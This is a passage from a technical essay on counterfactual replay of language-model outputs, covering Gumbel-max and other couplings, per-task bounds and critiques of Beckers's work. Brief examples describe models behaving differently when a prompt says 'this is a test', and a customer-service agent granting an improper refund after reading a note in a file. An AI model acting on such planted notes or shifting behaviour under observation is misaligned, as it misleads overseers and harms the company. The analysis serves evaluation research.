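How much the assumptions help varies from problem to problem. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) reports that pathwise monotonicity and stability can often tighten bounds a great deal. Lally and colleagues found much smaller gains from stability in their test environments. These are the average widths of their bounds on the probability of each possible next state:

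| Environment | No assumption | Stability | Stability and counterfactual monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation, more predictable | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.082 |
| Grid navigation, less predictable | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.138 |
| Frozen lake | 0.359 | 0.353 | 0.307 |
| Aircraft control | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.180 |

The randomness of the environment made far more difference than either assumption. The same should hold for language models. When a prompt largely determines the output, the coupling can make little difference.

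Lally and colleagues also tested what happens when a decision relies on one coupling. They derived one set of policies from Gumbel-max counterfactuals and another by maximising the worst result within the bounds, then scored both in the least favourable model that fitted the data. The second set did better in all five environments, averaging 1,660 against −85 in the sepsis task. This is unsurprising, since those policies were built for the worst case. After one disastrous sepsis episode, however, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average. The size of the gap still indicates how much worse a decision could turn out if the assumed coupling is wrong.

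A language model's full output is too large for this kind of search. Even the cancer model, with seven states, would have needed more than 10^41 variables if Haugh and Singal had not removed the impossible combinations. An evaluator can still run the search for a single decision token or a small set of scored outcomes.

### The argument for Gumbel noise

Ravfogel and colleagues offer a reason to single out Gumbel-max. It comes from a 1927 model of human judgment by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In that model, each option has a fixed strength, a random amount is added to each strength, and the person chooses the option with the largest total. Applied to a language model, the argument has three premises:

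1. The sampler adds a noise number to each token's logit and picks the largest sum.
2. The noise numbers are independent and all come from the same distribution.
3. The resulting probabilities are the softmax of the logits, meaning that each token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit.

With more than two tokens, only Gumbel noise satisfies all three. The proof uses Luce's choice axiom, under which the ratio between two options' probabilities does not depend on which other options are available. Softmax probabilities satisfy this axiom. The psychologist John Yellott showed in 1977 that Thurstone's model satisfies it for every subset of options only if the noise is Gumbel.

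The exception for two tokens is harmless. With two tokens, only the difference between their noise numbers affects the choice, so any additive noise with the right probabilities gives the table with the fewest changes.

A critic gains little by attacking the third premise, since language models normally define their probabilities this way. Rejecting independence does not help much either. Write U_i for the noise of token i and ℓ_i for its logit. Token i wins when

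U_j − U_i < ℓ_i − ℓ_j for every other token j.

As a function of the logits, the probability of this event is the joint distribution function of the noise differences. If the token probabilities are softmax for every set of logits, that function is fixed, and so is the distribution of the pairs that shared noise produces. For example, adding the same random number to every token's noise makes the noise values dependent but does not change which token wins.

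We should reject the first premise, because inverse transform sampling produces the same softmax probabilities without adding anything to the logits. The maximal coupling and the trained couplings of Lorberbom and colleagues do not have Thurstone's form either. A model's probabilities give no reason to prefer a sampler that uses a separate noise number for each token. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their use of Thurstone as "an appeal to precedent" and accept that other mechanisms can satisfy stability.

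The first premise also conflicts with counterfactual monotonicity. In the hedging example, the probability of refusal is 65% with additive noise, but monotonicity requires 60%. Someone who finds both ideas natural has to give one up, and can't use data from the model to decide which.

### Repeating the replay with a second coupling

No argument settles which coupling to use, but the evaluator can measure how much the answer depends on that choice. The simplest check is to replay the same episodes with a second coupling, such as inverse transform sampling with a fixed token order.

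This works even if only the text was saved. At each position, the evaluator divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens according to their probabilities under A, then draws u uniformly from the observed token's part. The replay under B uses the same u to pick its token. In the three-rating example, an evaluator who had used only Gumbel-max might have reported that an observed 2 would probably have stayed a 2. With inverse transform sampling, the 2 always becomes a 3 if the ratings are ordered 1-2-3 and never does if they are ordered 2-1-3, so that conclusion comes from the choice of sampler.

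When the evaluator generates new pairs instead, the second coupling also tests the code. The rate of the behaviour under each prompt must be the same with both couplings, apart from sampling error. If it is not, at least one sampler is drawing from the wrong probabilities. Matching rates don't show which coupling is correct. In one of Lally and colleagues' tests, the Gumbel-max estimate and the averaged bounds were both consistent with the true average return of a new policy, although they gave different results for individual episodes.

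The second coupling should differ substantially from the first. Independent noise is useful because it needs no new runs, as with the baseline for flips. For a single decision token, the evaluator can also construct the most opposed coupling by listing the tokens that count as the behaviour first, then using u under A and 1 − u under B. In the first cancer history, Haugh and Singal found that two simple couplings, independent noise and perfectly matched noise, roughly spanned the range between the bounds.

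Agreement between two couplings is weaker evidence than disagreement. They can agree because they are similar or, in long outputs, because the texts diverge early and both couplings then behave much like independent noise. The evaluator therefore also needs bounds that hold for couplings nobody has tried.

### Bounds for each task

The overall rates of 30% and 20% allow the share of "A only" pairs to lie anywhere between 10% and 30%. The evaluator usually knows more than this, because each task has its own pair of rates. Suppose the tasks fall into two equal groups:

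| | Rate under A | Rate under B | Possible "A only" share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First half of the tasks** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50–60% |
| **Second half of the tasks** | 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| **Average** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 25–30% |

On each task in the first half, the rate falls by 50 points, so at least 50% of pairs must have the behaviour under A only. That share cannot exceed 60%, the rate under A. In the second half, the behaviour never occurs under A, so the share is zero. Averaging the two halves gives a range of 25% to 30%, a quarter as wide as the range from the overall rates.

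The general formula, with w_k as the weight of task k, is

Σ w_k max(0, pA_k − pB_k) ≤ x ≤ Σ w_k min(pA_k, 1 − pB_k).

These limits are never wider than those from the overall rates. Increases and decreases on different tasks cancel in the overall rates, but each one counts in the sum. If every task has the same two rates, the two sets of limits are the same. The limits narrow most when the behaviour is nearly certain or nearly impossible on most tasks.

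The narrower range affects the other quantities too. The last two columns assume that a single two-way choice decides the behaviour on each task:

| Quantity | Overall rates only | Task by task | Gumbel-max | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour under A only | 10–30% | 25–30% | 25% | 27% |
| Behaviour under B only | 0–20% | 15–20% | 15% | 17% |
| Pairs that differ | 10–50% | 40–50% | 40% | 44% |
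| Behaviour seen under A would be absent under B | 33–100% | 83–100% | 83% | 90% |

Here the evaluator can make a claim about individual episodes that does not depend on the coupling. Every episode with the behaviour under A comes from the first half of the tasks, and at least five in six of these episodes would have lacked it under B. This rules out the answer of one third from the start of this section, even though the overall rates are the same. That answer relied on the assumption that the prompt only adds the behaviour, but in the second half of the tasks the prompt removes it.

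The evaluator must group episodes by something fixed before the model began to answer, such as the task. Grouping by a feature of the output, such as whether the model wrote "this looks like a test", would not work, because the same noise might not produce that feature under B.

Estimating the rates from a limited number of episodes can also make the bounds too narrow. Suppose a behaviour has a rate of 50% under both prompts on every task, so the true range for "A only" is 0% to 50%. With only ten episodes per prompt on each task, chance differences between the two estimated rates raise the average lower limit to about 9% and reduce the average upper limit to about 41%. With 100 episodes, each limit is off by about 3 points on average. If more runs are too expensive, the evaluator can split the episodes for each task in two, using the first half to choose which term applies inside the maximum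 or minimum and the second half to estimate that term. On average, this makes the range too wide instead of too narrow. For a one-token behaviour, the evaluator can avoid the problem by reading the exact rates from the network's probabilities.

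## Are replayed outputs the right counterfactuals?

Every coupling pairs an episode under A with a particular counterpart under B. Sander Beckers, who works on causation at University College London, argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that for a sampling model there is usually no such counterpart. To find out what a model that refused under A would have said under B, he would run it on B. Each new output is something the model might have said, and repeated runs show how likely each one was. He calls this rule the simple semantics.

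Under the simple semantics, an episode in the running example would have refused under B with probability 20%, the ordinary rate under B, whether it refused or complied under A. With Gumbel-max and a one-token choice, that probability is 67% if the episode refused under A and 0% if it complied.

### Beckers's theorem

Beckers reaches this answer by modelling chance without the noise term of a structural causal model. Beckers (2025), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, lets the same causes lead to different outcomes. Observing an outcome then shows what happened with the causes as they were, and nothing about what would have happened with other causes. This gives two rules for working out a counterfactual:

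1. If all of a variable's causes keep their actual values, the variable keeps its actual value too.
2. If any cause changes, the variable gets a fresh draw from its ordinary distribution, given the new causes.

For example, suppose you bet on tails and the coin lands heads. Your bet did not affect the toss, so under the first rule the toss stays as it was, and you would have won by betting on heads.

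In a language model, each token depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. Changing the prompt changes a cause of every token, so the second rule applies throughout. The first token is a fresh draw given prompt B, the second is a fresh draw given prompt B and the new first token, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of these draws gives the model's ordinary distribution of outputs under B (Beckers's Theorem 2).

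The proof is sound, but its result depends mostly on the second rule. That rule makes the outputs under A and B independent, so the simple semantics is equivalent to the independent coupling. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) defends the rule by appeal to completeness, arguing that if a model already includes every cause of an outcome, nothing remains that could link what happens under one condition to what would happen under another.

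The rule has an odd consequence for very small edits. In one of Beckers's examples, a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and every number is equally likely under each of two prompts. Suppose it picked 1 under the first prompt. Under the second, the simple semantics gives a 1 with probability 0.001, even though changing the prompt affected none of the probabilities. If the prompt had stayed the same, the first rule would have given a 1 with certainty. Adding a space to the prompt could therefore reduce the chance of getting the same number from 100% to 0.1%. Under Gumbel-max, identical probabilities and noise always give the same number.

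The theorem also covers only the model's own text. Suppose an agent queries a tool whose reply depends on the query and on chance. If the agent sends the same query under B, the first rule keeps the recorded reply, whereas a fresh run of the whole system would draw a new one. Beckers notes that the theorem fails for the same reason in decision processes where the next state depends only on the present one. In these processes, a later step can have the same causes as before even though an earlier step changed.

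### Idealised and literal samplers

One could object that a language model is not really nondeterministic, because a computer's random numbers come from a deterministic program. Beckers's answer uses two of the ways of representing the sampler described earlier. In the literal reading, the sampler is the program that actually ran, and in the idealised reading, it is pure chance, which the software only approximates.

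He prefers the idealised reading because the literal one depends on details that nobody asking the question cares about. Suppose the software takes its seed from the time of execution, and a user ran prompt A on a Tuesday. On the literal reading, "what would it have said under B?" and "what would it have said under B on Wednesday?" can have different answers. Computer scientists also usually use the idealised reading for programs that use random numbers, ignoring how the machine produces them.

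Beckers places Gumbel-max replay between the two readings. Like the literal reading, it includes the sampler's noise in the causal model, but like the idealised reading, it assumes that replacing the sampler leaves the model unchanged. He concludes that replay does not reveal what the model would have output. In his view, it adds a bias towards outputs similar to the original, a bias the researchers chose because such outputs are useful.

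### When the noise is on record

As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published a reply to Beckers, although his paper was part of a conference in Lisbon that July. The best reply would use his own rules.

If a system saves its generator state, the causal model can include the saved noise. The prompt does not affect the noise, so the first rule holds the noise at its actual value, like the coin toss. The text so far and the noise together determine each token, so the replay is the only counterfactual output under B in this model.

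*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* supports including the noise. It addresses a long dispute between Judea Pearl and Philip Dawid. Pearl makes any model with chance in it deterministic by adding hidden variables that determine how each case would respond to each condition. Dawid replies that these variables often correspond to nothing real, and that counterfactuals are then meaningless. In the paper, Beckers agrees that the variables often correspond to nothing real but thinks counterfactuals still have meaning without them. Where the variables are real, he accepts Pearl's account in full.

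Beckers counts a variable as real if we understand what it stands for, know that it exists, and can combine any of its values with any values of the other variables. A saved generator state meets these conditions, since an evaluator can read it and run it with any prompt. Beckers also requires a model to include all the causes of its outcomes, and he says we can do this for computer programs, including AI systems, because we built them. Under this requirement, a causal model of a running language model must include the generator state, because it is a cause of every token.

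Beckers also says that the literal approach is impossible in practice because language models keep no record of their internal steps. That is true when the software discards the random number generator's state, but Chatzi and colleagues save it. Evaluators also don't always have to replace the sampler, because PyTorch's default categorical sampler already implements Gumbel-max, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues note.

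"Bias" is a misleading word for the effect of Gumbel-max, because replay leaves the 20% refusal rate under B unchanged. Gumbel-max makes an episode's counterpart more similar to the episode than an independent draw would be, which is an error only if the independent draw was the right counterpart.

The reply is limited because a replay depends on the sampler as well as the network. If a company switched to another sampler with the same token probabilities, most people would say it still ran the same model, yet the replays could change. Beckers is right that claims about the model alone should not depend on the choice of sampler. The reply also fails when nobody recorded the noise, because inferring the noise from the text requires assuming a sampler. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) extends the point to models that predict, even perfectly, how an environment will respond to an action.

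### Explanations that need a different output

Counterparts that resemble the original output are a drawback in counterfactual explanation, where the goal is to find a small change to the input that would have produced a clearly different output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that a slightly higher income would have secured the loan. For a sampling model, Beckers looks for a prompt close to the original that makes a clearly different output likely. Gumbel-max tends to keep outputs similar, which makes such prompts harder to find.

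Suppose we say that an edit explains a refusal if it is more likely than not to remove the refusal. Deleting "this is a test" removes 80% of refusals when measured with fresh runs but only a third when measured with Gumbel-max replay, so the edit counts as an explanation only if we use fresh runs.

But fresh runs of the unedited prompt A would remove 70% of them, so an explanation has to separate the effect of the edit from chance.

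The rule that Beckers sketches for explanations does not do so. It considers an output y′ under the new prompt x* only if

d(y′, y)/d(x*, x) ≥ ε and P(y | x) ≤ P(y′ | x*),

where x and y are the original prompt and output, d measures distance, and ε is a threshold above 1. In words, the output must change by much more than the prompt did, and it must be at least as likely under the new prompt as the original output was under the old one.

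Suppose the model refused under A, and the edit adds a space that changes no probabilities. Compliance has probability 0.7 under the edited prompt, well above the 0.3 for refusal under the original. The distance ratio is also larger than it would be for deleting the test wording, because adding a space is a smaller edit. The space therefore passes more easily than the deletion, even though it has no effect. Requiring the edit to raise the probability of the new output would fix this.

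### Testing the stable-outcome rule

Beckers also offers a way to favour similar outputs without noise. Under Definition 5 in the preprint of his paper, the "stable" outcomes are the one that occurred and any whose probability rose by a larger factor. Definition 7 removes all other outcomes from the ordinary distribution under the new prompt and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The rule needs only the model's probabilities, so it works with any sampler.

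The earlier two-token example, in which an edit raises the probability of "A" from 0.6 to 0.7, shows whether the rule is a coupling.

If the original run gave "A", only "A" is stable, so the rule returns "A" with certainty. If it gave "B", both tokens are stable, so the rule removes nothing and returns "A" with probability 0.7. The overall frequency of "A" is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

| Method | "A" after an original "A" | "A" after an original "B" | "A" overall |
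|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh run | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Gumbel-max replay | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Stable-outcome rule | 100% | 70% | 88% |

The model produces "A" 70% of the time under the edited text. The stable-outcome rule produces it more often, because it keeps every "A" and converts too many "B"s to "A", so the rule is not a coupling.

In the running example, the rule leaves every compliant episode compliant and keeps only 20% of the refusals. It would therefore predict refusals in 6% of episodes under B, although the true rate is 20%. An evaluator who averaged its results would report that the test wording raises refusals by 24 percentage points instead of 10.

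A tiny change in a token's probability can also have a large effect. If a token has probability 0.5 under both prompts, the rule gives it an overall frequency of 0.5. If the second prompt raises its probability to 0.501, the frequency rises to 0.75.

Beckers uses the earlier example with complying, hedging and refusing to argue that his framework avoids an unexplained preference of Gumbel-max. After a hedge under A, Gumbel-max gives a refusal under B 65% of the time, while his stable-outcome rule gives one 60% of the time, the same as a fresh run. His criticism of Gumbel-max is fair, because stability alone does not require the extra 5 points. But his rule goes wrong on the other episodes. Over all episodes it gives compliance 28% of the time, although the model complies in 40% of runs under B. A stable coupling can send 60% of hedges to refusal, but it has to keep 80% of the compliant episodes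 compliant, and his rule keeps only 40%.

Beckers describes the rule as deliberately biased, so it may still be useful for selecting outputs of a certain kind. An evaluator cannot use it to estimate flip rates or average effects, or to replace Gumbel-max when the results must match how the model behaves.

### Keeping the meaning instead of the tokens

A different objection accepts that something should carry over from the original episode but denies that it should be a preference for particular tokens. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, by Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, carries over a label that describes what the output means, such as "cautious" or "angry". The method has three steps:

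1. Label the original action, and infer the noise behind that label.
2. Use this noise to draw a label in the new situation.
3. Draw an action from the model in the new situation, weighted by how well each action fits the new label.

Recall the player who hid from a bear by choosing option 2 and then met a lion, where option 2 meant facing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that facing the bear had probability 0.4, hiding 0.4 and running 0.2. The player was thus cautious with probability 0.6. With the lion, the two cautious options have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and facing it has 0.5. If Gumbel-max selects the labels, caution persists with probability 0.5/0.6, or 83%:

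| Action in the lion scene | Fresh run | Token-level replay | Label-level replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 (cautious) | 30% | 0% | 50% |
| Option 2 (face the lion) | 50% | 100% | 17% |
| Option 3 (cautious) | 20% | 0% | 33% |

Token-level replay always picks option 2, because its probability rose by the largest factor. Label-level replay usually picks a cautious option, and it also passes the test that the stable-outcome rule failed. The 40% of players who faced the bear always face the lion, and the other 60% face it 17% of the time, so overall 0.6 × 0.17 + 0.4 × 1, or about 50%, of players face the lion. The paper proves in Proposition 1 that its method always averages back to the model's ordinary distribution.

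Besides the Reddit comments described earlier, Pona and colleagues tested 250 short biographies. They gave GPT2-XL the first eight words or word parts of each one and steered its activations from male-focused towards female-focused text. They then checked whether the person's profession survived. In further tests, GPT-4o-mini sorted the outputs into topics that it had proposed itself:

| Test | Label changed: token replay | Label changed: abstract method | Original label more likely than in a fresh run: token replay | Original label more likely than in a fresh run: abstract method |
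|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, profession | 40% | 4% | 59% | 98% |
| Biographies, proposed topics | 38% | 12% | 73% | 98% |
| Reddit, proposed topics, GPT2-XL | 54% | 27% | 48% | 87% |
| Reddit, proposed topics, Llama-3.2-1B | 67% | 41% | 47% | 75% |

"Label changed" means that the most probable label after the replay differed from the original one, so these figures can understate how often individual outputs change label. In 72–82% of comparisons, repeated outputs from the abstract method also resembled one another more than repeated token-level replays did.

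The token-level figures are a problem for anyone who wants replays to preserve meaning. For the Reddit topics, token-level replay made the original topic more likely in fewer than half of cases. The abstract method's figures are less informative, for the same reason as in the emotion test.

Its results also depend on the classifiers, which had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.85 for professions and 0.63 for emotions. In the paper's example, token-level replay turns a journalist's biography into that of a woman who earned a law degree and is now "managing editor" of a weekly column. The classifier labels her an attorney, but a human reader would probably say she is still a journalist.

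Choosing other labels can reverse the answer. Suppose the evaluator sorts the player's actions by whether the player stays put or moves, and both cautious options with the lion involve moving. Hiding from the bear then counts as staying put, which has probability 0.8 with the bear and 0.5 with the lion. A player who hid from the bear stays put again with probability 0.5/0.8, and so faces the lion 62.5% of the time, compared with 17% under the first set of labels.

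The method needs a coupling for the labels too. The paper demonstrates it on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures that marks which choices cause harm. After a harmful choice in one scene, the abstract method made harmful choices more likely in the next. But in these games the scene and the action fully determine the label. If we read the method literally, its first step has no label noise to infer, so the method reduces to a fresh run. The original label can become more likely only if shared noise selects the label itself, as in the lion example, and many couplings could do that.

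Preserving a label can also hide the effect under study. Ravfogel and colleagues found that steering a model's gender associations sometimes changed the professions it gave people. An auditor using a method that holds the profession fixed would miss these changes. The method suits simulating a consistent character better, because the user has already decided that, for example, a cautious player should remain cautious.

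### Logged runs, explanations and forecasts

Replay suits questions about a particular logged run. Suppose a customer-service agent grants an improper refund after reading a note in the customer's file, and the company saved the sampling noise. If the agent doesn't grant the refund when engineers replay the run without the note, then the refund depended on the note in that system with those random numbers. This claim is stronger if the sampler was already in use when the agent granted the refund than if an investigator chose it afterwards.

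*Twin Rollouts* (2026) uses shared noise in a similar way with a model that generates video in response to a player's actions. The researchers branch one run into two with different actions and the same noise, and use a simulator to find which parts of the picture the action can affect. The two branches should match everywhere else. They nearly do, and the remaining differences are faults in the model, which independent noise would hide by adding random differences in the same areas.

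To explain why a model tends to refuse, an evaluator should compare fresh runs under the original prompt with fresh runs under several edited prompts. Deleting the test wording lowers the refusal rate by 10 points, and an edit that lowers it by 25 points would explain more. Fresh runs are also the fair standard when a model must predict its own answer to another prompt, which Beckers proposes as a test of whether models explain themselves accurately. The model could in principle predict that it would refuse about 20% of the time, but we can't expect it to predict a replay because it has no access to the sampler's noise.

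The noise from an old episode is irrelevant to new ones, because each new episode is sampled with new random numbers. A company that plans to delete the test wording and wants to know how often its model will then refuse needs only the 20% rate under B.
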